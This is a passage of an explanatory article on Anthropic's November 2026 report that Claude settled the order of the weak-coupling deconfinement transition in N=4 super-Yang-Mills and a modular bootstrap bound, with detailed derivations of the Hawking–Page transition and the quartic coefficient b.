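# Claude's November 2026 results on black holes and quantum gravity

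## What was announced, and the physics needed to follow it

On 17 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes*, that its model Claude had settled two questions about black holes and quantum gravity. Each result has its own preprint. The first came from a calculation that physicists set up in 2003 but never finished. Claude finished it and found that the abrupt transition in which a black hole appears in a hot gas stays abrupt even where the usual description of gravity as a smooth spacetime fails. The second concerned the modular bootstrap, a method for ruling out candidate theories of quantum gravity. Claude found the exact limit of what the simplest form of the method can rule out.

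The documents differ on which Claude did the work. The title tag and one-line description of Anthropic's page credit Claude Fable 5.2, while the heading and opening summary give only "Claude". The claim had appeared about a week before the page, at the launch of Fable 5.2, where Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read weblog, quoted it. The preprint on the first problem is older still, dated 7 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), it names the system only as an internal Claude research model, with no version. That could be Fable 5.2 before its release or some other model, so only "Claude" fits all the documents.

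### Why gravity and quantum mechanics do not combine easily

A theory of quantum gravity would describe gravity in accordance with quantum mechanics, but no such theory has yet been found for our universe. General relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Matter curves spacetime, and the curvature affects how matter moves. This curvature has a definite value at every point. In quantum mechanics, however, a particle generally has no definite position before a measurement, and the theory gives only the probabilities of the possible results. If the position of a mass is indefinite, the curvature it produces is unlikely to be definite either.

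An obvious remedy is to quantise general relativity the way physicists quantised electromagnetism, by turning the variables of the classical theory into operators, the mathematical objects that represent measurable quantities in quantum mechanics. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) explains why this approach has problems from the start. The order of multiplication matters for operators but not for ordinary numbers, so a single classical theory leads to several inequivalent quantum theories. Also, nothing guarantees that the resulting quantum theory reduces to general relativity at large scales.

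Another difficulty arises when theorists calculate how gravitons, the quanta of the gravitational field, scatter off one another. Gravity gets stronger as the energy of the colliding particles rises, and the corrections from ever shorter distances grow without limit. Theorists can absorb the infinities only by adding infinitely many new constants to the theory. The unknown corrections are negligible at ordinary energies, but they become as large as the main effect near the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A collider that probed such distances would need about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider.

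With experiments so far out of reach, theorists look for guidance in black holes. UCSB's *On Physics*, an introduction from the physics department in Santa Barbara, starts from the escape velocity, the speed that a ball needs in order to leave the Earth for good. Compress the Earth and this speed goes up. At a radius of about nine millimetres it reaches the speed of light, and since nothing moves faster than light, nothing gets out. But gravity near a black hole also disrupts the surrounding quantum fields and produces particles that stream outward and carry energy away. Stephen Hawking discovered this in 1974. The particles have the same spread of energies as the glow of a warm body, which means that a black hole has a temperature. In Planck units, where the speed of light and the constants of Newton, Planck and Boltzmann all equal 1, the temperature of a black hole of mass M is

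T = 1/(8πM).

A heavier black hole is therefore colder. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the formula gives a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, far too low for any telescope to detect.

Anything with an energy and a temperature also has an entropy. For a black hole it is S = A/4, where A is the area of the horizon in Planck units. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of roughly 10⁷⁷. In every other part of physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, such as the possible positions and speeds of the molecules in a bottle of air. General relativity has no such arrangements to count, because mass, charge and spin fix a resting or rotating black hole completely. Harlow and Shaghoulian (2021) call the standard derivation of A/4 "unreasonably powerful" because it gives the entropy using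 only the low-energy theory of gravity, even though the arrangements belong to an unknown underlying theory. A candidate for that theory has to describe the arrangements, and counting them has to give A/4.

The formula's dependence on area is also unusual. The entropy of a gas at fixed density is proportional to its volume, but a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, as though a record of everything inside could fit on that surface. In the 1990s this observation led to the idea that a theory of gravity might be equivalent to a theory on the boundary of space.

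### Anti-de Sitter space and holographic duality

A black hole in empty space never reaches a lasting balance with its surroundings. It loses mass as it radiates, which makes it hotter and makes it radiate faster. To work out which state a hot system settles into at a given temperature, physicists have to consider a black hole in a box whose walls reflect the radiation back.

Anti-de Sitter space, or AdS, is a curved spacetime that acts as such a box without having walls. Its curvature is negative, like that of a saddle, and the same everywhere. Any point can be taken as the centre, and gravity pulls everything back towards it, more strongly the further out one goes. A ball thrown outward from the centre returns after the same time however hard it is thrown. Light reaches the edge, which is infinitely far away, in a finite time by a clock at the centre, and with the usual conditions at the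 edge it reflects and comes back. The radius of curvature, L, is the only length needed to describe the space. It sets these times and serves as the size of the box.

Hawking and Don Page showed in 1983 that AdS space holds a thin gas of particles at low temperature, but above a certain temperature it instead holds a large black hole in balance with its own radiation. This abrupt change is called the Hawking–Page transition. Our universe is not an AdS space. Its expansion is speeding up, and its vacuum energy has the opposite sign. Elia (2026), in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*, an article in the Spanish newspaper *El Folio*, rightly separates the new results from astronomy for this reason. The results concern idealised model universes, and no observation of a real black hole bears on them.

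AdS is more than a convenient box because of holographic duality, also called AdS/CFT. Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997 that a theory of quantum gravity in AdS is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the interior, as a hologram has one fewer than the scene it reproduces. Every state of the gravity theory corresponds to a state of the boundary theory with the same energy, so the two theories have the same list of energies and, at any temperature, the same entropy. A black hole in the interior corresponds to a hot plasma on the boundary, and the puzzling entropy A/4 is the ordinary entropy of that plasma, which comes from the many possible states of its constituents.

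No one has derived the duality from first principles, but it has passed many quantitative tests. Most theorists in the field treat it as the definition of quantum gravity in AdS, since the boundary theory is of a familiar kind and is complete in itself. The duality lets physicists turn a question about black holes into a question about a theory without gravity, though that question may still be very hard.

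### N=4 super-Yang-Mills and its two numbers

The best-studied case of the duality relates string theory to N=4 super-Yang-Mills. String theory is a quantum theory that includes gravity and whose elementary objects are tiny vibrating strings. Its spacetime here is five-dimensional AdS times a five-dimensional sphere. N=4 super-Yang-Mills is a gauge theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time.

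The theory of the quarks and gluons inside the proton is a gauge theory. Each quark carries one of three "colours", a kind of charge, and the gluons that bind quarks together form three-by-three matrices. N=4 super-Yang-Mills is another gauge theory, in which the number of colours is a free parameter N and all the fields are N-by-N matrices. It contains one gluon field, six fields without spin and four kinds of matter particle similar to electrons. The 4 in its name is unrelated to N and counts its supersymmetries, which are symmetries that exchange force-carrying and matter particles. Four is the most that a four-dimensional theory without gravity can have. This much symmetry makes many calculations feasible that would be hopeless for real quarks and gluons, so theorists use the theory to test ideas and methods. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) reports that he set AI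 companies a scattering calculation from this area of research and that Claude completed it a month later.

Besides N, one number fixes the theory. If g is the strength of the basic interaction between the fields, the relevant combination is the 't Hooft coupling,

λ = g²N.

The factor N appears because a gluon can interact through N different intermediate colours, and their contributions add up. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills, unlike in the theory of real quarks, the interaction strength does not change with energy, so a theorist can choose one value of λ and use it at every energy.

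Both numbers have a meaning in the dual spacetime. N controls the quantum fluctuations of gravity. Newton's constant, measured against the size of the AdS space, falls as 1/N², so a very large N makes the fluctuations negligible. The coupling λ controls how large the space is compared with the strings in it:

L / (string length) = λ^(1/4).

The radius of curvature is ten string lengths at λ = 10,000 and one string length at λ = 1. For smaller λ, it would be less than the length of a string. A string is the finest probe the theory has and cannot resolve a shape smaller than itself, so spacetime has no definite shape when λ is small, even if N is so large that gravity hardly fluctuates.

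When λ is large, the lightest particle that gets its mass from a string's vibration has an energy of about 2λ^(1/4) in units of 1/L. Physicists can then leave out such heavy particles and work with Einstein's equations and a few extra fields. As λ goes to zero, this energy drops to 2, the same as that of the lightest particles in the graviton's family. The energies of a tower of other string states fall too, and Einstein's equations don't include any of these string states.

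The gauge theory, by contrast, is easier to work with at small λ, where the fields interact weakly and one can calculate step by step in powers of λ. At large λ this series is no longer useful, and one calculates with the geometry instead. *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed, 2026) explains that the gravity calculation becomes impossible as spacetime loses its shape, while the quantum side remains calculable in principle. Because the two methods work at opposite ends of the range, a result from one end can't be assumed to hold at the other.

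To compare the gauge theory with a black hole in AdS, physicists place it on the boundary of that space, which at any moment is a three-dimensional sphere. Lines of force from a colour charge cannot leave a closed space like a sphere, so all the colour charges must cancel. At low temperature this leaves only colourless combinations of gluons and their partners, and the number of light ones does not grow with N. This is the confined phase. At high temperature, in the deconfined phase, the roughly N² entries of each matrix contribute separately and form a plasma. At a fixed temperature, a system settles into the state with the lowest free energy, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy. *Constraining large $N$ CFTs from holographic entanglement* (2026) describes the weakly coupled theory as a gas of "glueballs" with a free energy of order 1 below the transition, and a plasma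 with an energy of order N² above it. When λ is exactly zero, the transition occurs at a temperature of 0.38, in units of one over the sphere's radius.

The gas of glueballs corresponds to the gas in AdS, and the plasma corresponds to the black hole. The deconfinement transition in the gauge theory, from glueballs to plasma, therefore corresponds to the Hawking–Page transition. It exists even at small λ, where no one can describe the black hole's geometry, but that doesn't settle whether it is abrupt there.

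### Abrupt and continuous transitions

At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100 °C. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.3 million joules as it turns to steam, but its temperature stays constant. Its volume increases about 1,600 times. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order transition, and the heat absorbed without raising the temperature is the latent heat. Liquid and steam are separate states, each with its own free energy, and the two free energies cross at 100 °C. Near that temperature, both states can exist. Clean water in a smooth vessel can stay liquid a few degrees above its boiling point until a disturbance makes it boil suddenly. Whether the vessel contains liquid or steam therefore depends on its history as well as its temperature, an effect called hysteresis.

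A magnet loses its magnetism differently. As iron warms, its magnetisation shrinks and reaches zero at 770 °C without a jump. There is no latent heat, and magnetic and non-magnetic states do not compete at any temperature. This is a second-order transition, in which the state changes continuously even though the two phases differ in kind. Magnetisation is a convenient marker of the change because it is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. In the gauge theory, the equivalent marker is the Polyakov loop, written u₁, which is zero in the confined phase and non-zero in the deconfined phase.

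Knowing the two phases is not enough to determine the order of the transition between them. In water, the difference between liquid and steam shrinks as the pressure rises, and it vanishes at 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. The order of a transition can also change in gauge theories. *Confining strings in the reconfined phase of trace deformed three dimensional SU(2) Yang-Mills theory* (2026) reports a computer simulation of a simpler gauge theory with two colours, in which an extra term in the equations restores confinement at temperatures where the theory would otherwise deconfine. On the hotter side of the range, the simulation showed strong hysteresis, which is typical of a first-order transition. On the cooler side, it showed a peak in the response of the Polyakov loop instead. The paper proposes that a continuous transition, of the same type as the magnet's, becomes first-order at a particular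 point along the transition line. This theory is very different from N=4 super-Yang-Mills, and the result does not carry over, but it does show that a modest change in conditions can alter the order of a transition, so the order has to be calculated.

A transition of either order is strictly sharp only in a system with infinitely many parts. A kettle of water holds so many molecules that its transition is sharp for practical purposes. A gauge theory on a sphere of fixed size can't gain parts by growing in volume, but its matrices gain entries as N increases, and the transition becomes sharp as N goes to infinity. All statements about the order of this transition refer to that limit.

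At large λ, the Hawking–Page transition is first-order. AdS filled with gas and AdS with a large black hole are distinct geometries that both exist near the transition temperature, and the energy jumps by an amount of order N² from the first to the second. For small λ, as EconoTimes reports, the 2003 study left open whether there is a single first-order transition or two continuous ones, which depends on the sign of the quartic coefficient b.

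### Two-dimensional theories and three-dimensional gravity

The modular bootstrap is used in a lower-dimensional version of the same duality. The gravitational theory is set in a three-dimensional AdS space (two dimensions of space and one of time), and its dual is a two-dimensional conformal field theory (one of space and one of time).

A conformal field theory, or CFT, is a quantum theory that looks the same at every scale. N=4 super-Yang-Mills is an example in four dimensions. A more tangible example is the two-dimensional CFT that describes a thin magnetic film at exactly the temperature where its magnetisation vanishes. At that temperature, the film has patches of aligned atoms of every size, and an enlarged picture of a small region is statistically indistinguishable from a picture of a large one.

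At any moment the boundary of three-dimensional AdS is a circle. A CFT on a circle normally has a discrete list of energy levels, as a guitar string has a discrete list of notes. If the circle has a circumference of 2π, the energies are

E = Δ − c/12,

where Δ is zero for the vacuum, the state of lowest energy, and positive for all others in the theories that matter here. Each level also has a spin, a whole number that records the momentum around the circle. The number c is the central charge (no relation to the speed of light), and it measures how many degrees of freedom the theory has. One free field without mass or spin has c = 1, and twenty-four independent copies of it have c = 24. The simplest model of the thin magnet has c = 1/2.

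In the dual theory, the central charge measures the size of space through the relation c = 3L/2G, where L is again the radius of curvature and G is Newton's constant. In three dimensions, G has units of length if Planck's constant and the speed of light equal 1. A large c therefore means that space curves gently on the scale of quantum gravity. A CFT with a small c has no smooth dual geometry, and even a large c does not guarantee one, because the list of energies must also be of the right kind.

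Three-dimensional gravity is much simpler than gravity in our world and has no gravitational waves that travel through the interior. It does have black holes when the curvature is negative, which makes it useful for studying them. The energy levels of the CFT correspond to what such a universe can contain. The vacuum corresponds to empty AdS, low levels to light particles, and levels from about Δ = c/12 upward to black holes.

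In slides for a conference on quantum gravity, Rastelli states the simplest question about this inventory: given c, how high can the first non-trivial level be? Levels obtained from the vacuum by disturbing only the boundary of the space do not count, because every theory of this type has them. For gravity, the question is how heavy the lightest object in a universe can be before the theory becomes inconsistent. The modular bootstrap derives an upper limit from a symmetry of the torus, the doughnut-shaped surface formed when space and time both close into circles. Its simplest version ignores the spins of the levels and gives the spinless bound, the subject of Claude's second result.

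## How the 2003 problem was posed: from a black hole to the sign of one number

Aharony, Marsano and colleagues (2003) showed in *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition in Weakly Coupled Large N Gauge Theories* that the order of the transition at small λ depends only on the sign of one number, the quartic coefficient b. They did not know the sign, and finding it is the first of the two problems Claude solved. Their argument uses only the gauge theory. They wanted to compare the small-λ transition with the one at large λ, where a short black hole calculation gives every detail.

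### The black hole transition in five dimensions

Hawking and Page's 1983 calculation relies on a link between temperature and time. In quantum mechanics, a state of energy E picks up a factor e^(−iEt) over a time t. In a system at temperature T, the same state has the statistical weight e^(−E/T). The two expressions agree if t is the imaginary number −i/T. Adding up the weights of all states therefore amounts to letting the system evolve for an imaginary time of length 1/T and requiring it to return to its starting state. This makes imaginary time a circle of length 1/T, called the thermal circle, which is shorter for hotter systems.

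To find out what AdS space contains at temperature T, physicists look for smooth solutions of Einstein's equations whose boundary is a sphere times a thermal circle whose length depends on T. Hawking and Page found two kinds. The first is AdS space with its time closed into a circle, which represents the thin gas, whose energy is too low to bend the space noticeably. This solution exists at every temperature because the circle can have any length. The second kind contains a black hole. Hawking and Page worked with three dimensions of space, and Witten (1998), in *Anti-de Sitter Space, Thermal Phase Transition, And Confinement In Gauge Theories*, extended their formulas to any number. The case relevant to N=4 super-Yang-Mills has four dimensions of space and one of time.

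Let r be the radius of the black hole's horizon and ρ the distance from the centre. At distance ρ, the thermal circle has length √f/T, where

f(ρ) = 1 + ρ²/L² − μ/ρ².

The constant μ is proportional to the mass of the black hole, and its value follows from the condition that f vanishes at the horizon. The thermal circle therefore shrinks to a point there, as circles on a sheet of paper shrink to a point at their common centre. If someone cuts a wedge out of the paper and joins the edges, the centre becomes the sharp tip of a cone. The black hole solution has a sharp tip of this kind too, unless the thermal circle has exactly the length 4π/f′(r). This condition determines the temperature:

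T = (2r² + L²)/(2πrL²).

A very small black hole is hot and cools as it grows, just as in empty space. Its temperature reaches a minimum of √2/(πL) ≈ 0.450/L when r is about 0.71L. Beyond that size, the temperature rises as the black hole grows. So there is no black hole solution below the minimum temperature, and there are two at each temperature above it. The smaller of the two is unstable. If it absorbs a little radiation, it becomes colder than its surroundings, absorbs more, and keeps growing. If it loses a little, it heats up and evaporates. The larger one heats up when it absorbs energy and then gives that energy back, so it can remain in balance with the gas.

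Whether the large black hole or the gas wins at a given temperature depends on their free energies. Each solution gives a free energy proportional to the volume of its spacetime, and both volumes are infinite. Witten, following Hawking and Page, cuts both spacetimes off at the same large radius, adjusts the thermal circle of the gas so that the two boundaries match there, and subtracts. The difference stays finite as the cut-off moves outward. For the five-dimensional black hole it gives

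F = πr²(L² − r²)/(8GL²),

measured from the free energy of the gas. A black hole with r less than L has a positive free energy and loses to the gas. One with r greater than L has a negative free energy and wins. The two are equal at r = L, where the temperature is

T = 3/(2πL) ≈ 0.477/L.

This is the Hawking–Page transition. As the temperature passes this value, the stable state jumps from a space without a horizon to one with a black hole whose horizon is already as large as the radius of curvature. In this duality Newton's constant is G = πL³/(2N²), so the energy jumps by 3N²/(2L), which is the latent heat, and the entropy jumps by πN².

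The small black hole marks the barrier between the gas and the large black hole. At a temperature of 0.477/L, its radius is L/2 and its free energy is 3N²/(64L), higher than that of either state. The gas can cross this barrier only through a fluctuation, and the barrier's height grows as N². At very large N the gas can therefore survive well above 0.477/L, like water that stays liquid above its boiling point.

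### The same transition in the gauge theory

Witten showed that the two geometries have the properties of the confined and deconfined phases. The simplest evidence is how their free energies depend on N. The free energy of the black hole is proportional to 1/G and hence to N², like that of the plasma. The free energy of the gas, like that of the glueballs, does not grow with N. The glueballs are traces of products of matrices, such as tr(M₁M₂M₃), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The number of such traces with a few factors depends on the number of ways to order the factors, not on N.

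The Polyakov loop gives a second and sharper comparison. It measures the extra free energy F_q that a single, immovable quark would add to the system:

|u₁| = e^(−F_q/T).

The free energy of adding a quark is infinite in the confined phase, which makes u₁ zero, and finite in the deconfined phase. A stationary quark's path is the thermal circle. In the dual spacetime, a string hangs from the quark into the interior and sweeps out a surface as time runs round the circle. That surface must be a disc with the thermal circle as its edge.

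In the black hole solution such a disc exists, because the thermal circle shrinks to a point at the horizon. In the solution for the gas, the circle never shrinks to a point, so no disc can fill it and u₁ vanishes. The order parameter of the gauge theory therefore reflects the shape of spacetime. Physicists still use this criterion. Fliss and Frenkel (2026), in *Signatures of Bulk Topology from the 't Hooft Worldsheet*, study simpler systems of large matrices and determine from the matrices' Feynman diagrams alone whether the thermal circle shrinks to a point in the dual space.

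The colour charges on a sphere must cancel, so it cannot hold a single quark. The average of u₁ is therefore zero in both phases. In the deconfined phase, u₁ has a definite size but an arbitrary phase angle, and its average is zero only because the contributions from different angles cancel. The size |u₁| still distinguishes the two phases, and the formulas below depend only on |u₁|.

### Counting states when λ is zero

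Witten's argument covers large λ. When λ is exactly zero, the fields do not interact, but every state on the sphere must still be colourless, and this requirement alone produces a transition.

Aharony and colleagues illustrate the reason with a toy system that has two kinds of matrix excitation, A and B, each with one unit of energy. A colourless state of energy E is a trace of E letters, such as tr(AABAB), and there are 2^E words of that length. Moving the last letter to the front does not change a trace, so up to E words can give the same state. With ten letters, 1,024 words give 108 different traces. The number of states therefore grows exponentially with energy, roughly as 2^E.

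The statistical weight e^(−E/T) falls exponentially as energy increases. At low temperature it falls faster than the number of states grows, so high-energy states contribute little. The two rates are equal at T = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, called the Hagedorn temperature, and above it the sum over states diverges. String theory also has a Hagedorn temperature, because the number of ways a string can vibrate grows exponentially with energy. This similarity is probably not a coincidence, since a long trace is a closed chain of letters and behaves much like a closed string.

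For any finite N the exponential growth must stop, because long traces are not independent of short ones. For two-by-two matrices, for example, tr(M³) = ½[3 tr(M) tr(M²) − (tr M)³]. At large N these relations become important only when the energy is of order N², which is also the energy of the plasma. The divergence therefore signals that the gas of glueballs is about to be replaced by something else.

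N=4 super-Yang-Mills has infinitely many letters, one for each way that one of its fields can vibrate on the sphere. Let R be the radius of the sphere and define

x = e^(−1/(TR)),

so that a letter of energy E/R has weight x^E. The total weight of the letters from the fields without spin and the gluon field is

z_B(x) = (6x + 12x² − 2x³)/(1 − x)³,

and that of the letters from the matter particles is

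z_F(x) = 16x^(3/2)/(1 − x)³.

The term 6x comes from the six spinless fields in their lowest mode, with energy 1/R. The factor 16x^(3/2) comes from sixteen matter modes of energy 3/(2R), and the gluon field starts at energy 2/R. Traces with k letters contribute about z^k/k, where z = z_B + z_F. Summing over all k gives −ln(1 − z), which diverges when z reaches 1.

The equation z = 1 looks awkward, but with y = √x it factorises:

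1 − z = (1 + y)(1 − 4y + y²)/(1 − y)³.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is y = 2 − √3. Squaring it gives x = 7 − 4√3 ≈ 0.0718, and the Hagedorn temperature of the free theory is

T_H = −1/(R ln x) ≈ 0.380/R.

As a check, z_B is 0.615 and z_F is 0.385 at this value of x, and they sum to 1. For a theory with only gluons, the same method gives a Hagedorn temperature exactly twice as high, 0.759/R.

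### The integral over one matrix

Counting traces works up to the Hagedorn temperature but fails above it, because traces are no longer a good way to list the states. Another method of selecting colourless states works at all temperatures. A colour rotation is a unitary N-by-N matrix U, which generalises an ordinary rotation. A colourless state stays the same under every U, while the coloured states change in such a way that their contributions cancel in the average over all U. One can therefore include every state, coloured or not, insert a rotation U, and average over U at the end. The full sum over states, Z, becomes

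Z = ∫ dU exp{ Σₘ (1/m) [z_B(x^m) + (−1)^(m+1) z_F(x^m)] tr(U^m) tr(U†^m) },

where m runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and U† is the inverse of U. The product of two traces appears because each letter is a matrix with two colour indices and U acts on both. The terms with m greater than 1 account for identical particles, and the alternating sign accounts for the rule that no two identical matter particles can be in the same state. For the free theory this formula is exact at any N.

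Sundborg derived this integral and the resulting transition in *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory* (1999). Few people noticed the paper, and Aharony and colleagues say they learned of it only after rederiving all its results.

They also derived the integral in a second way that explains what U means. On a sphere, every vibration of the fields costs energy except one. That one is the part of the gluon field that points along the thermal circle and has the same value everywhere on the sphere. All other modes have a restoring force, so one can calculate their effects in powers of λ. For the exceptional mode this is impossible even at tiny λ, because nothing holds it near zero. Aharony and colleagues therefore dealt with all the other modes first and kept the exceptional one for the end. What remains is an integral over the matrix U, which now describes how the colour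 of a quark changes when the quark goes once round the thermal circle. Its trace divided by N is the Polyakov loop. Going round n times gives

uₙ = tr(Uⁿ)/N,

and uₙ is called the nth winding mode. This derivation has the great advantage that it still applies when λ is not zero.

A unitary matrix has N eigenvalues, each of which is a point on a circle, so a theory with infinitely many vibrations comes down to the positions of N points. If the points are spread evenly, every uₙ is zero. If they all sit at one place, every uₙ has size 1. In terms of the winding modes, the integrand is e^(−S) with

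S = N² Σₙ mₙ²|uₙ|²,  mₙ² = [1 − z_B(xⁿ) + (−1)ⁿ z_F(xⁿ)]/n.

The 1 in the bracket comes from the measure dU, which makes the points repel one another. The other two terms come from the thermal excitations and make the points attract, more strongly as the temperature rises. Because S contains the factor N², at large N only the arrangement with the lowest S matters, and the free energy is T times that lowest value.

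At low temperature every mₙ² is positive, and S reaches its minimum of zero when the points are spread evenly. This is the confined phase. As the temperature rises, m₁² = 1 − z is the first coefficient to vanish, at the Hagedorn temperature. At that temperature m₂² is still about 0.49, so the Polyakov loop is the only winding mode that becomes unstable.

### Why the free theory leaves the order open

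Exactly at T_H, the term with u₁ disappears from S. The density of points on the circle can then be

(1 + 2|u₁| cos θ)/2π

for any |u₁| from 0 to ½, and all these arrangements have the same S. A value greater than ½ would make this density negative at θ = π, which is impossible. Just above T_H, the coefficient m₁² is negative and the lowest S lies at the far end of the range. The Polyakov loop therefore jumps from 0 to ½, and the free energy starts to fall as

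F ≈ −0.988 N²(T − T_H).

The slope gives the jump in entropy, 0.988N². Multiplying this by T_H gives the latent heat, 3N²/(8R). Setting R equal to L allows a comparison with the black hole. The latent heat of the Hawking–Page transition is 3N²/(2L), exactly four times as large.

Aharony and colleagues classify the free transition as first-order because of this jump. Unlike the boiling of water, however, it has no barrier between the phases and no range of temperatures in which both can exist. The confined phase is stable up to T_H, and the deconfined phase is stable down to T_H. If one adds energy slowly at the transition, the system passes through all the intermediate values of |u₁| at constant temperature.

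This exact balance at λ = 0 does not determine what happens when the fields interact. A ball on a level table can rest anywhere, but the slightest slope decides where it rolls. Near T_H the quadratic term in u₁ is almost zero, so a small additional term dominates, however weak the interaction that causes it. The transition can therefore be first-order at λ = 0 and second-order at λ = 0.001.

### What interactions can add

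Interactions could add many terms to S, but a symmetry excludes most of them. At large N, S stays the same when all the points move round the circle by the same angle φ. This shift multiplies uₙ by e^(inφ), so the winding numbers in every allowed term must add up to zero. This rule allows terms such as |u₁|² and |u₁|⁴ but excludes u₁³. With only three colours, the symmetry is weaker and allows u₁³, which is enough to make a transition first-order. At large N that term is absent, so whether the transition is first-order depends on the quartic term.

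Aharony and colleagues also worked out the power of λ at which each term first appears. In a Feynman diagram for matrix fields, every closed line of colour contributes one trace. The diagrams that matter at large N contain two traces at order 1, up to three at order λ and up to four at order λ². One or more of these can be the trivial trace u₀ = 1. At order λ, this corrects m₁², which shifts the Hagedorn temperature slightly without changing the order of the transition. A genuine |u₁|⁴ term needs four traces, so it first appears at order λ², from diagrams with three loops.

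One more contribution of the same size is easy to overlook. The second winding mode u₂ is zero in the free theory near the transition, but with interactions a non-zero u₁ pulls it away from zero. To the required accuracy, the relevant terms are

S/N² = m₁²|u₁|² + m₂²|u₂|² + λI(u₂*u₁² + u₂u₁*²) + λ²A|u₁|⁴,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate, and I and A are numbers that come from the diagrams with two and three loops. For a given u₁, the value of u₂ that minimises S is

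u₂ = −λIu₁²/m₂².

Putting this back gives +λ²I²|u₁|⁴/m₂² from the second term and −2λ²I²|u₁|⁴/m₂² from the third. The two combine with the last term, and what remains is an effective action for the Polyakov loop alone:

S = N²(m²|u₁|² + b|u₁|⁴),  b = λ²(A − I²/m₂²).

From here on m² is short for m₁².

The contribution of u₂ can only lower b, because m₂² is positive and I² cannot be negative. More generally, a mode that is free to adjust can only lower S. With m₂² ≈ 0.49 at the transition, u₂ subtracts about 2.05I² from A. This favors a first-order transition but does not guarantee one, since A can be larger than the amount subtracted. A calculation that left out u₂ could therefore get the wrong sign for b and predict the wrong kind of transition. The third and higher winding modes affect only terms with six or more powers of u₁, which are negligible at weak coupling.

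The quartic term matters only in a range of temperatures whose width is of order λ², and b hardly changes across that range. So b is needed only at the Hagedorn temperature of the free theory.

### If b is negative

Near the Hagedorn temperature, m² falls linearly as the temperature rises, with m² = K(T_H − T). T_H in this formula includes the small shift of order λ, and K is about 10.4R in the free theory. The formula for S holds when |u₁| is at most about ½. Above that, a gap opens among the points on the circle, and S rises steeply.

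Suppose that b is negative. At |u₁| = ½,

S/N² = m²/4 − |b|/16,

while in the confined phase S is zero. The two are equal when m² = |b|/4, and there the Polyakov loop jumps from 0 to about ½. The transition temperature is

T = T_H − |b|/(4K),

which is below the Hagedorn temperature by about 0.024|b|/R. Aharony and colleagues print |b|/(2K) instead of |b|/(4K) in this formula, but their own condition m² = |b|/4 gives the smaller shift. The temperature T_H − |b|/(2K) does have a meaning, since it is where a second local minimum of S first appears near |u₁| = ½.

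This transition has the barrier that the free theory lacks. At the transition temperature S has a maximum at |u₁| ≈ 0.35, and its height is N²|b|/64. Between the appearance of the second minimum and the Hagedorn temperature, both phases can exist, and the system can remain in the wrong one. The same three stages occur at large λ:

| Stage as the temperature rises | Small λ, negative b | Large λ |
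|---|---|---|
| The deconfined phase becomes possible | T_H − \|b\|/(2K) | 0.450/L, where black holes first exist |
| The free energies cross | T_H − \|b\|/(4K) | 0.477/L, the Hawking–Page transition |
| The confined phase becomes unstable | T_H | about 0.11λ^(1/4)/L, the Hagedorn temperature of the strings |

At small λ, all three temperatures lie within a narrow range of order λ², but at large λ the last is far from the other two. For λ = 10,000 it is roughly 1.1/L, more than twice the Hawking–Page transition temperature.

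The unstable states at the top of the barrier are also similar. At small λ, if b is negative, these states get colder when they gain energy. The small black hole does the same at large λ, and it also lies between the two stable phases. A negative b would therefore mean that the transition at small λ has the same structure as the one with black holes, even though spacetime has no definite shape at small λ. Claude found that b is negative, with a value of −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ² according to EconoTimes.

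### If b is positive

With a positive b, nothing competes with the confined phase below the Hagedorn temperature, since both terms in S are then positive. Once m² becomes negative, S has its minimum at

|u₁|² = |m²|/(2b),

and its value there is −N²m⁴/(4b). The Polyakov loop starts from zero at T_H and grows as the square root of T − T_H, with no jump. The free energy falls as the square of T − T_H, so the energy is continuous and there is no latent heat. This is a second-order transition, like the loss of magnetism in iron.

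The smooth growth lasts only until |u₁| reaches ½, at T = T_H + b/(2K). There the density of points on the circle falls to zero at one place, and further heating opens a gap. This is another transition, but a very mild one, which physicists call third-order. The energy and heat capacity are continuous, and only the rate at which the heat capacity changes with temperature jumps. David Gross and Witten had found a transition of this type in a simpler, two-dimensional gauge theory.

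In the phase between the two transitions, the energy rises steadily from nearly zero to about 3N²/(8R), the amount that the free theory absorbs all at once. This phase has no stable counterpart at large λ. Aharony and colleagues suggested that its dual would contain "a strange new type of stable black hole". A positive b would also mean that the transition is continuous at small λ and abrupt at large λ, so it would have to change from one type to the other at some intermediate λ.

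Aharony and colleagues tested both cases on a simplified integral over U, whose exponent contains only |tr U|² and |tr U|⁴. They could solve it at large N even where the points on the circle leave a gap, and the solution confirmed that there is a single abrupt transition for negative b and two continuous ones for positive b. The next term, |u₁|⁶, would be needed to decide between the cases only if b were exactly zero, and no known symmetry of the theory makes b vanish. They wrote in 2003 that they were calculating b for N=4 super-Yang-Mills and hoped to publish the answer soon.

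## What the calculation requires and why it went undone for more than twenty years

The answer for N=4 super-Yang-Mills did not follow soon. Two years later the same five physicists published b for pure Yang-Mills theory, a simpler theory whose only fields are gluons. They put this theory on a small three-dimensional sphere, where its interactions are weak, and found that b is negative (Aharony, Marsano and colleagues, 2005, *A First Order Deconfinement Transition in Large N Yang-Mills Theory*). Calculating b for N=4 super-Yang-Mills requires the same steps with more kinds of field, so the gluon calculation is a good guide to the work involved.

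### From fields to sums

A field on a sphere vibrates in patterns called spherical harmonics, much as a guitar string vibrates at its fundamental note and overtones. Each pattern has a whole number j, which is larger for finer patterns and takes the place of momentum. For gluons, j starts at 1. There are 2j(j + 2) patterns with number j, each with energy (j + 1)/R, which gives six patterns of energy 2/R, sixteen of energy 3/R and thirty of energy 4/R. The first step is to write the gluon field as a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by an N-by-N matrix that changes with time. The field theory then becomes an infinite set of oscillating matrices.

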